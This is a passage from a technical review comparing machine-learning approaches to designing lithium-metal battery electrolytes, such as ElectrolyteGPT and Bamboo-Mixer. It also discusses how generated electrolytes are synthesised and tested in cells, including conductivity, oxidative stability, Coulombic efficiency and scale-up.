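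The same referee asked about solvent mixtures. The authors answered that there would be too many to list, and that 50 solvents allow 2,450 pairs and 196,000 triples. The correct numbers are 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triples. Even with ten mixing ratios for each triple, the total would be less than the million electrolytes they had already searched. Their argument does hold once a search includes more solvents, several salts and concentrations, and additives.

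As a more feasible alternative, the authors proposed inverse design, "where an optimal formulation is directly generated based on desired electrolyte properties". ElectrolyteGPT takes this approach. But the authors' second reason for avoiding mixtures was that there were hardly any data on them in anode-free cells, and a generator needs those data too.

All three referees eventually recommended publication.

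### A search through 720 mixtures

Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep active learning and knowledge transfer for rapid discovery of lithium metal battery electrolytes*, applied active learning to mixtures by keeping the list of candidates short. The team, mainly from Peking and Tsinghua universities, chose four salts, three concentrations, six solvents and three additives. Each electrolyte had one salt, two solvents in equal volumes and either one additive at 5% by weight or none, which gives 4 × 3 × 15 × 4 = 720 recipes. The laboratory could test 32 cells at a time.

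Mixtures are difficult for an ordinary Gaussian process because it assumes that similar recipes perform similarly, but the team found that changing a single ingredient could abruptly lengthen or shorten a cell's life. The team therefore used deep kernel learning, in which a neural network learns to place recipes close together if they perform alike, even when their ingredients differ. The Gaussian process then works with these positions.

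The team used Thompson sampling to choose a batch of 32 cells. For each cell, the software draws one plausible version of the model at random and picks the best recipe under that version. The draws differ more where the data leave more doubt, which spreads out the batch so that the cells don't all test variations of one idea.

After three rounds, Hong and colleagues had electrolytes that lasted three times as long as leading existing ones. They estimated that this took 4.4% of what a thorough test of all 720 recipes would have required. They then worked out which ingredients went well together and used these patterns to design four more complex mixtures outside the original 720. All four outlasted every electrolyte in the original search. With a few more measurements, they also used the patterns to help find better recipes for full cells with a nickel-rich positive electrode, including some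 with newly added molecules.

The first stage used symmetric cells, which have lithium metal on both sides. Because they hold such a large reserve of lithium, a threefold longer life doesn't correspond to a particular Coulombic efficiency. These tests are also slow. At the current the team used, each cycle takes about eight hours, so a cell that lasts 100 cycles occupies a test channel for about a month.

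### Bamboo-Mixer and ElectrolyteGPT

ByteDance's Bamboo-Mixer generates recipes for mixtures instead of searching a list of them. It combines a model that predicts an electrolyte's properties with a second model that generates a recipe from target properties. In April 2025, Yang and colleagues described it as, to their knowledge, the first generative machine-learning framework for designing molecular mixtures.

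The predictor learned in stages: first from about 240,000 property values of single molecules, then from 104,657 simulated mixtures, and finally from 10,407 measured conductivities. Instead of predicting each conductivity directly, it fills in the constants of a formula:

σ(T, c) = (A / η) · c^n₁ · exp[−(B · c^n₂ + D) / (T − T₀)]

Here σ is the conductivity, T the temperature, c the share of salt and η the estimated viscosity of the solvents. The model supplies A, B, D, T₀ and the exponents n₁ and n₂ for each combination of ingredients. As salt is added, c^n₁ grows and the exponential term shrinks, which reproduces the usual peak in conductivity. One calculation gives the whole curve, and the model can't easily make physically absurd predictions between the measured points.

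The generator is a diffusion model. It starts with random numbers and removes noise step by step until they describe an electrolyte with the requested properties. A decoder then converts the numbers into molecules and amounts. It matches each molecule to the nearest one on a fixed list, so the generator, unlike ElectrolyteGPT, can't propose a new solvent.

The two systems also have different targets. Bamboo-Mixer takes a target conductivity and a target anion ratio. The anion ratio stands in for CE because Yang and colleagues had only a few hundred CE measurements. ElectrolyteGPT has a target for CE itself, as well as for viscosity and oxidative stability. These are closer to what a battery needs, but ElectrolyteGPT's developers faced the same shortage of data.

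Bamboo-Mixer works best near the averages of its training data, which were 5.57 mS/cm for conductivity and 0.269 for anion ratio. When asked for 5 mS/cm and a ratio of 0.3, it generated accurate and varied recipes. At 30 mS/cm and 0.7, its recipes were further from the targets and less varied.

A chemist can specify part of the recipe. When the team required more than 20% ethylene carbonate, steering the generator towards this condition raised the success rate 30-fold. When it required more than 20% each of three common carbonates, none of over 10,000 unsteered recipes qualified, but the steered generator found some that did. A manufacturer that wants to improve an existing electrolyte rather than replace it would probably value this control more than new molecules.

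The weakness of the ByteDance work is its circular evaluation. The team used the same predictor to label the 30,000 recipes for training the generator and to evaluate the generator's output. Kim and colleagues tested ElectrolyteGPT's output in the laboratory, which is a much stronger check, even if they could test only a few electrolytes.

### Generating single molecules

Zhang and colleagues, at Uppsala and Chalmers universities, limited their generator to solvents. It builds each molecule as a graph of atoms and bonds. They first trained it on their 115,756 battery-related structures, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for molecules that scored well. The scores came from separate predictors of melting point, viscosity, redox potential and two measures of how a solvent interacts with ions.

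This approach needs many structures but relatively few property values. The viscosity predictor was trained on 664 molecules and the dielectric constant predictor on 200. The properties all belong to the solvent alone, so nobody has to choose a salt or a concentration, but the system also can't optimize for conductivity or Coulombic efficiency.

In its strictest rediscovery test, the team removed a set of fluorinated and phosphorus-containing solvents from the training data and gave the model no reward for producing them. The model then generated about 200,000 molecules, which included roughly 30% of the removed solvents. This is respectable for a blind test, but 200,000 molecules are far too many to make. For its actual designs, the team used predicted properties, ease of synthesis and literature searches to select only about one candidate in 5,000. It didn't test the selected candidates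 in cells.

Training with rewards raised the rediscovery rate by a factor of 2.5 to 4 in the main comparison. Continuing this training for too long made the outputs less varied and less novel, so the team recommends stopping early.

Liu, Chu and colleagues (2025), in *Multitarget Generate Electrolyte Additive for Lithium Metal Batteries*, tested a generated molecule in cells. They selected 14,019 molecules from a general chemical database and assembled five property values for each, 70,095 in total. Their model used this data to generate DFEPN, a flame-retardant additive built on a ring of phosphorus and nitrogen atoms. DFEPN is closely related to PFPN, a flame retardant that battery researchers already use.

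The team added each compound at 5% by weight to a commercial electrolyte and cycled lithium metal cells with a lithium iron phosphate positive electrode. The lithium foil was either 50 or 450 micrometres thick.

| Electrolyte | Capacity left after 100 cycles, thin foil | Capacity left after 200 cycles, thick foil |
|---|---|---|
| No additive | 3.1% | 49.6% |
| PFPN | 23.5% | 80.7% |
| DFEPN | 31.3% | 75.5% |

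Liu and colleagues stress the thin-foil result, in which DFEPN kept ten times as much capacity as the plain electrolyte and a third more than PFPN, but PFPN did better with thick foil. The thin-foil test is more relevant to a practical battery, but the DFEPN cell still performed poorly in it, losing more than two thirds of its capacity after 100 cycles. On bare copper, coulombic efficiency with DFEPN averaged about 92% once it had stabilised. An anode-free cell with that efficiency would fall below 80% of its capacity within three cycles.

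DFEPN shows that a generator can produce a molecule that works in a battery and outperforms its closest relative in at least one test. But the base electrolyte limits how much any additive can help, and this generator cannot change it.

### Matching the method to the budget

| System | Data behind it | Can it leave the list of known molecules? | Does it set ratios? | Tested in cells? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
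| SMI-TED-IC (Zohair and colleagues) | 13,666 conductivities | No | Yes, by ranking random recipes | No, conductivity only |
| Chicago active learning (Ma and colleagues) | 58 cells, then 65 solvents | No | No, one solvent | Yes, anode-free |
| Peking–Tsinghua active learning (Hong and colleagues) | Three rounds on 32 test channels | No | No, equal volumes at first | Yes, symmetric and full cells |
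| Bamboo-Mixer (Yang and colleagues) | 10,407 conductivities and 104,657 simulations | No | Yes, for solvents | No, predictor only |
| Uppsala–Chalmers generator (Zhang and colleagues) | 115,756 structures and smaller property sets | Yes | No | No |
| DFEPN generator (Liu and colleagues) | 70,095 property values | Yes | No, fixed at 5% | Yes, lithium metal |
| ElectrolyteGPT | Curated database of unstated size | Yes | Yes | Yes, anode-free |

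Screening is the best choice when thousands of measurements already exist and the ingredients are readily available. It takes little lab work; Zohair and colleagues needed 16 mixtures and a conductivity meter. Someone who wants a more conductive lithium-ion electrolyte should start with screening, but someone working on lithium metal should screen for Coulombic efficiency or follow up quickly with cell tests.

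Active learning suits a laboratory that can run cells but has little data. Chicago's search used about a hundred cells. If each round needs two weeks for delivery and one for cycling, seven rounds would take about five months, most of it spent waiting for chemicals. The method also produces a consistent dataset that includes failures, which published data usually lack. For a first project on lithium metal, active learning is probably the safest way to spend a small budget.

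If a company has already chosen its ingredients, a mixture generator like Bamboo-Mixer can suggest proportions, especially when part of the recipe has to stay the same. Active learning can be a good alternative if there are few ingredients and the target is cycle life, which Bamboo-Mixer measures only indirectly.

Generating new molecules makes sense when searching the known ones no longer yields improvements and the laboratory has chemists who can synthesise the candidates. The Chicago team had reached the limits of known molecules by its seventh round, when almost no promising ones were for sale. Ma told Dailing that a generative model would mean "we're no longer limited by the existing literature".

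ElectrolyteGPT is the most ambitious approach in the table because it can change the solvent and the rest of the recipe together. It is worth the extra effort if a new solvent needs a different salt concentration or partner to work well, because a search at a fixed 1 mole per litre would miss that solvent. However, it needs the most varied data and leaves chemists with the most to make and test. A laboratory could reduce that work by using active learning to choose which generated electrolytes to test, then retraining the generator on the results.

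## Making the generated electrolytes and testing them in cells

Kim and colleagues report in their abstract that they synthesised solvents generated by ElectrolyteGPT and mixed the generated formulations. They found that these formulations can meet the target properties and support long-term cycling in anode-free lithium metal cells. The abstract doesn't name the solvents, compare measured values with the targets, or state how many cycles the cells lasted. The University of Chicago's announcement says that "a number of compositions" performed "on par with the state of the art", but doesn't name the electrolytes they matched.

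How much this means depends on how the tests were done. Kumar and colleagues' study of 15 purchased solvents, from the same laboratory, is the best guide to that. Ke-Hsin Wang, who is second author on the ElectrolyteGPT paper, did all its experiments. The settings may have changed, but the methods are standard in the field.

### Making a new solvent

The model generates a solvent as a SMILES string, and a chemist then has to find reactions that produce it. Williamson synthesis, a common route to ethers, joins two fragments through an oxygen atom. A strong base removes the hydrogen from an alcohol's hydroxyl group, and the oxygen then bonds to a carbon atom of a second molecule.

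Kumar and colleagues used this reaction to make a sturdier version of a solvent that had decomposed. They added about 7 grams of an alcohol to sodium hydride, the base, at 0 °C, followed by a compound that supplies a methyl group, and stirred the mixture overnight. They then washed and dried the product, evaporated the leftover solvent and distilled the product twice under reduced pressure. The yield was 55%, or a little over 4 grams, which is enough for about 80 coin cells at 50 microlitres of electrolyte each.

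Purification matters as much as the reaction. If 1% of the liquid by weight in an anode-free cell of the laboratory's design were leftover alcohol, the alcohol's hydroxyl groups could use up about 4% of the cell's lithium. A good solvent can therefore fail because of an impurity, so a team should report the purity of each generated solvent before attributing a cell's result to the model.

Water does similar damage. The Chicago team dried most purchased solvents for at least three days over molecular sieves, which are porous pellets that trap water. It also dried the salts under vacuum and mixed the electrolytes in a glovebox. Commercial ingredients don't have to be synthesized, but they still need drying.

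### Clear, cloudy or frozen

Only nine of the 15 solvents passed the next check, which was to dissolve at least 1 mole of the salt LiFSA per litre. One that failed was bis(fluoromethyl) ether, which has one fewer carbon atom on each side of the oxygen than bis(2-fluoroethyl) ether, one of the best known solvents.

The study's most successful solvent, 1-ethoxy-2-methylpropane (EMP), almost failed too. With 1 mole of salt per litre, the liquid separated into two phases, but with 2 moles it stayed uniform. Few people would expect more salt to fix this. A chemist who fixes a generated recipe this way has changed it, so the paper should list the original as a failure and the fixed version as partly the chemist's work.

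*Integrating Molecular Dynamics and Machine Learning for Solvation‐Guided Electrolyte Optimization* (2025) reports 11 model-guided recipes. Four froze or separated, so the researchers could test only the other seven in cells. Three of those had a clearly higher Coulombic efficiency (CE) than the reference, which is a success rate of 43% for the recipes tested but 27% for all 11 designed.

A clear liquid can also degrade later. Kumar and colleagues found that solvents with acetal groups, in which one carbon atom holds two ether oxygens, changed colour within a month of mixing with LiFSA because traces of water were splitting the molecules. A test on fresh electrolyte would miss this, and a battery may spend months in a warehouse before use. A recipe that is clear in a laboratory at 23 °C can also freeze in a car in winter.

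### Conductivity and viscosity

Chemists usually measure conductivity by impedance spectroscopy, which uses a small alternating voltage between two metal electrodes. A steady voltage would make ions pile up at the electrodes, but an alternating one reverses before this happens. At high frequency, the remaining resistance R comes mainly from the liquid. For electrodes of area A at a distance d, the conductivity is:

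κ = d / (R A)

With electrodes of 1 square centimetre placed 0.1 centimetres apart, a resistance of 10 ohms gives 0.01 siemens per centimetre, or 10 mS/cm.

The Chicago laboratory uses stainless-steel electrodes in a coin cell and multiplies the measured conductivity by a cell constant of 13. If that constant is 10% too high, every conductivity will be 10% too high. This error hardly affects a ranking of electrolytes measured in the same cell, but it can change whether a recipe appears to meet a target of 10 mS/cm.

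The method also counts the current carried by negative ions, which doesn't help charge the battery. If an electrolyte has a conductivity of 10 mS/cm and lithium carries 30% of the current, lithium contributes 3 mS/cm. Lithium contributes more, 3.6 mS/cm, in an electrolyte with a conductivity of 6 mS/cm if it carries 60% of the current.

Viscosity is simpler to measure. An instrument records the force needed to turn a spindle in the liquid, or how fast a ball falls through it. The main risks are poor temperature control and evaporation, which makes the liquid saltier and thicker. EMP evaporates so readily that Kumar and colleagues sealed each cell within 20 seconds of adding it.

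An electrolyte with low viscosity may still not soak into the separator, the porous plastic sheet between the electrodes. The team had to use a different separator for some electrolytes that wetted the usual one poorly. None of the four properties named in the ElectrolyteGPT abstract covers wetting, so a recipe could meet all its targets and still perform badly in a cell.

### Oxidative stability

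To measure oxidative stability, Kumar and colleagues raised the voltage between a lithium electrode and aluminium foil to 6 volts, at 1 millivolt per second, and recorded the current. At that rate, the voltage rises by a tenth of a volt in less than two minutes. A charged battery may stay above 4 volts for days, long enough for a slow reaction to cause significant damage.

The cut-off current can also change the result considerably. If the current grows tenfold with every 0.3 volts, reducing the cut-off from 0.01 to 0.001 milliamperes per square centimetre lowers the reported stability by 0.3 volts.

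Flat aluminium foil is a less demanding test than a real positive electrode, which is porous, has far more surface, and contains metals that can speed up the electrolyte's breakdown. Foil can also make an electrolyte look less stable than it is. Salts such as LiFSI (the Chicago team's LiFSA) can corrode aluminium at ordinary concentrations, so a rise in current may come from the metal and not the solvent. *Metal Battery Anode* contrasts this with highly concentrated electrolytes, which suppress the corrosion. A stricter test holds a cell with a real positive electrode at a fixed high voltage for many hours and records the leakage current.

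Cycling data can't always fill this gap. The Chicago laboratory usually uses lithium iron phosphate as the positive electrode in anode-free tests, and cells with it charge to only about 3.65 volts. If Kim and colleagues used this electrode, their cycling results are no evidence that the electrolytes withstand the higher voltages of a nickel-rich battery.

### Coulombic efficiency by the Aurbach protocol

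A quick way to estimate CE is the modified Aurbach protocol, named after the electrochemist Doron Aurbach. The cell has lithium foil on one side and bare copper on the other. Kumar and colleagues ran it at 0.5 milliamperes per square centimetre:

1. Plate 5 milliampere-hours per square centimetre (mAh/cm²) of lithium onto the copper and strip it off. This first cycle forms a film on the copper and doesn't count towards the result.
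2. Plate 5 mAh/cm² again, as a reservoir.
3. Strip 1 mAh/cm² from the reservoir and plate it back, ten times.
4. Strip off all the lithium that will still come away, stopping at 1 volt.

The formula divides all the lithium stripped by all the lithium plated:

CE = (n·Qc + Qs) / (n·Qc + Qt)

Here n is the number of short cycles, Qc the charge moved in each, Qt the charge used to plate the reservoir and Qs the charge recovered in the final strip. If n = 10, Qc = 1, Qt = 5 and Qs = 4.9 mAh/cm², the result is 14.9 / 15, or 99.3%.

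The test takes nearly four days, including a ten-hour rest at the start. It has to be very precise because only Qs varies. A CE of 99.8% gives a Qs of 4.970 mAh/cm², and 99.9% gives 4.985. The difference equals less than two minutes of a final strip that lasts about ten hours, but the higher CE doubles the life of an anode-free cell.

The protocol is also less demanding on the electrolyte than an anode-free battery would be. It excludes first-cycle losses and covers only ten short cycles. Each cycle uses a fifth of the lithium reservoir, so new lithium deposits mostly on existing lithium rather than on bare copper.

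The alternative is to plate and strip the full amount for hundreds of cycles and average the efficiencies. This shows how the electrolyte ages, but the researcher chooses which cycles to include. *Metal Battery Anode*, a review by Toyota's North American research institute and Tohoku University, collects published values from both methods:

| Electrolyte | First cycle | Average over many cycles | Aurbach protocol |
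|---|---|---|---|
| 4 M LiFSI in 1,2-dimethoxyethane | – | 99.1% | – |
| LiFSI in 1,2-dimethoxyethane with a fluorinated diluent | about 98.5% | 99.3% | – |
| 7 M LiFSI in fluoroethylene carbonate | 89% | 99.6% (cycles 300–400) | – |
| 1.2 M LiFSI in F5DEE | about 97.5% | 99.90% (cycles 100–600) | 99.5% |
| 1 M LiFSI in DBE, an ether, with toluene | – | – | 99.70% |

F5DEE, the fluorinated ether that the Chicago team used as a benchmark in its active-learning study, has two reported Coulombic efficiencies, 99.5% and 99.90%. Both measurements can be correct, but an anode-free cell would last about five times as long at the higher value. A team that measured 99.6% for its own electrolyte with the Aurbach protocol would judge it better or worse than F5DEE depending on which value it used for comparison.

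The electrolyte based on fluoroethylene carbonate has a high average efficiency only because the average starts at cycle 300. It lost 11% of its lithium in the first cycle, and its efficiency varied by about ±1.5 percentage points from cycle to cycle, which is several times the difference between a mediocre electrolyte and an excellent one.

The voltage curve is often more informative than the final number. With chlorinated solvents, Kumar and colleagues saw the voltage spike, or hit the cut-off as soon as stripping began, because the solvent reacted with the lithium. A fluorinated carbonate gave smooth curves, but the voltage needed to move the lithium rose gradually over the ten cycles. The team suspects that a poor film kept breaking and rebuilding, making it harder for lithium to pass.

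### Cells with no spare lithium

Nikodimos, Shitaw and colleagues argue in *Anode-Free Batteries* (2026) that anode-free cells allow a more accurate evaluation because they have no excess metal to make up for losses. In the 2025 study with the frozen recipes, for example, the best electrolyte had a CE of 98.3%, which would reduce an anode-free cell to 80% of its capacity in 13 cycles. Yet the team's best electrolytes held their capacity for more than 150 cycles in full cells. The lithium foil in those cells was half a millimetre thick and the positive electrode was very thin, so the foil held roughly 300 times as much lithium as the electrode could use.

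Kumar and colleagues tested their best solvent, EMP, in anode-free cells with a copper collector and a lithium iron phosphate electrode of about 1.86 mAh/cm². After two slow cycles, each charge or discharge took about three hours. With 2 moles of salt per litre, the Coulombic efficiency averaged 98.91% between the 11th and 60th cycles, close to the 98.84% from the Aurbach protocol. This agreement suggests that the cells faded mainly because they lost lithium at the copper. It is also a reason to trust the quicker Aurbach test for similar ethers.

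The average excludes the first ten cycles, which are often the worst. Even at 98.91% from the start, the cell would have kept only about half its capacity after 60 cycles.

Anode-free cells differ in how soon lithium loss lowers their capacity. Nickel-rich positive electrodes release more lithium in the first charge than they take back in the first discharge. If one releases 220 milliampere-hours per gram and takes back 200, up to 20 can stay on the copper as a reserve. The cell can then lose lithium for several cycles before its capacity drops. Lithium iron phosphate leaves little or no such reserve. The type of positive electrode therefore matters in judging the "long-term cycling" in the ElectrolyteGPT abstract.

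The number of cycles matters even more. Keeping 80% of the capacity for 50 cycles requires an average CE of about 99.55%, while 200 cycles require 99.89%. Other researchers had run anode-free cells for more than 200 cycles by 2023, so 50 cycles would be a respectable start for a generated electrolyte but would not match the best.

### Which state of the art?

Kumar and colleagues list six solvents as the state of the art: F5DEE, four other fluorinated ethers, and ethanesulfonyl fluoride. One of the ethers, E3F1, came from Amanchukwu's own laboratory. With LiFSA, all six give efficiencies above 99.0%. The phrase "on par with the state of the art" probably refers to electrolytes from this group, but their performance varies widely. An anode-free cell with an efficiency of 99.0% would last only a tenth as long as one with F5DEE's best value.

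Kumar and colleagues, from the same laboratory, also write that their improved EMP electrolytes rival the state of the art in anode-free cells, but they mainly compare them with an easier target, 1,2-dimethoxyethane, a cheap ether that chemists have used for decades. At 4 moles of salt per litre, EMP averaged 99.22% and the older solvent 99.15%. At those rates, a cell would have 63% of its capacity left after 60 cycles with EMP and 60% with the older solvent. EMP is a useful find, but this result is closer to a tie with a standard solvent than to a match for F5DEE at its best.

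A team should also test the reference electrolyte in its own cells and explain any large difference from the published value, because a weak reference makes any new electrolyte look better. In the 2025 study, the reference was a concentrated solution of LiFSI in 1,2-dimethoxyethane, with a CE of 97.6%. The Toyota review lists 99.1% for a similar solution, measured at a fifth of the current. The lower current may explain part of the difference.

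Even with a fair reference, the design of the cell can determine which electrolyte performs best. *Data-driven interfacial regulations through molecular additive screening for batteries and electrocatalysis*, a review from July 2026, reports that the generated additive DFEPN retained capacity better than its relative PFPN, although the order was reversed with thick lithium foil. A claim that ElectrolyteGPT's recipes match the best electrolytes would be much more convincing if it held in more than one type of cell.

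### Counting the failures

Kumar and colleagues reported what happened to all 15 of their solvents, which makes it possible to count the losses at each step.

| Step | Solvents left |
|---|---|
| Chosen and bought | 15 |
| Dissolved at least 1 mole of salt per litre | 9 |
| Plated and stripped smoothly | 4 |
| CE above 95% | 3 |
| CE above 98% | 1 |

A paper about EMP alone would have described the same discovery but left out the other 14 attempts. The team picked these solvents from a map of chemical similarity, choosing some close to the best known solvents and some far away. The table therefore doesn't predict how often ElectrolyteGPT succeeds, but it does provide a baseline for a generator to improve on.

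"A number of compositions" refers to the successes but not to how many electrolytes were tested, so it doesn't give a success rate. Four good electrolytes out of ten would be impressive, while four out of 200 might be no better than a chemist's guesses. Small samples also leave a lot of doubt. If 4 of 10 candidates work, the 95% range for the true rate is about 17% to 69%, compared with 31% to 50% for 40 out of 100. For 1 out of 15, the range is roughly 1% to 30%, which overlaps with the range for 4 out of 10, so even that apparently large lead over the map would be weak evidence that a generator had done better.

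Repeat cells are the cheapest safeguard against mistaking random variation for a better electrolyte. The Aurbach results for EMP had a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points over at least three cells. If ten equally good electrolytes with that much variation were each tested in a single cell, the best result would typically be about 0.23 points above the true value, enough to turn 99.5% into 99.7%. Using three cells for each electrolyte cuts the error to about 0.13 points. Testing the winner again in fresh cells and reporting only the new result removes the bias.

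The hardest question is whether the model designs better electrolytes than experienced chemists. To answer it, a laboratory could ask such chemists for their own recipes, with the same ingredients, budget and number of attempts. The people assembling the cells should receive coded bottles so they don't know which recipes came from the model. Without this comparison, good results may only reflect the laboratory's skill at making electrolytes.

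*Closed-loop discovery of fluorinated electrolyte additives for high-voltage lithium-metal batteries* comes closer to this standard because it used a blind ranking by experts. The team also ran four electrochemical tests and returned all the results to the models, including the unfavourable ones. Adding some of the experts' own nominations to the pool would have allowed a direct comparison between people and models.

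### From a coin cell to a product

The amount of electrolyte is one of the largest differences between a laboratory cell and a commercial one. The Chicago cells hold 50 microlitres for a capacity of about 2.1 milliampere-hours, or 24 microlitres per milliampere-hour. A practical lithium metal battery can use only about 2 or 3. By a rough estimate, the cells in the 2025 study held about 200, because they had 120 microlitres and a very thin positive electrode. Lithium consumes electrolyte as the cell cycles. The coin cells have plenty to spare, but a commercial cell with the same recipe may dry out long before its lithium is used up.

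A thicker positive electrode also makes the test harder, because each charge plates more lithium, but it is where most of the energy comes from. Menkin and colleagues varied the electrode's loading (its capacity per unit area) from 2 to 10 mAh/cm² in their model, and found that the energy density of cells with thin lithium rose from about 220 to 380 watt-hours per kilogram. They assumed that the electrolyte only just filled the pores. Leaving out the lithium foil isn't enough to make a cell energy-dense, although the ElectrolyteGPT abstract describes its anode-free cells that way. A cell like those in the EMP study, with a loading of 1.86 mAh/cm² and a large excess of electrolyte, would be far below Menkin's figures.

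Pouch cells are a more realistic test than coin cells. They are flat, sealed bags that can hold several layers of electrodes, and they swell if the electrolyte gives off gas, which a coin cell's rigid steel case can hide. The closed-loop additive study tested its two leading additives in pouch cells charged to 4.6 volts, with 24 milligrams of positive electrode per square centimetre. This is roughly 5 mAh/cm², more than twice the loading in the Chicago cells. Pouch cells also need far more solvent, and the 4 grams from the synthesis described above might fill only one small pouch cell.

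Cost can rule out an electrolyte that passes every test. Raising the concentration from 1 to 4 moles per litre improves the efficiency of many ethers, but it takes about 750 grams of LiFSI per litre instead of 190. The thicker liquid also soaks into the electrodes more slowly, which can slow production.

Many fluorinated solvents are, or resemble, PFAS, persistent chemicals that Kumar and colleagues name as an environmental concern. They present EMP as evidence that good solvents don't need fluorine, but the EMP electrolytes that did best in the Aurbach test still contained it. The highest result, 99.28%, came from a mixture with a diluent that is about two thirds fluorine by weight. Without the diluent, the highest was 99.14%, at 4 moles per litre, from an electrolyte with fluorine in its salt.

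Removing fluorine can also make a solvent easier to ignite. Light ethers such as EMP and 1,2-dimethoxyethane catch fire readily. Before an electrolyte becomes a product, engineers therefore need to measure its flash point, do a burning test on the liquid, and run abuse tests in which they heat, crush or short-circuit charged cells. Kim and colleagues mention in their abstract that electrolytes affect safety, but flammability isn't among the four target properties they name there.

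Lithium-ion batteries are the standard this work has to meet. According to *Metal Battery Anode*, they can last thousands of cycles and store at least 270 watt-hours per kilogram, and they cost about $101 per kilowatt-hour in 2021. The review also lists milestones for lithium metal, including a pouch cell that kept 76% of its capacity after 600 cycles.
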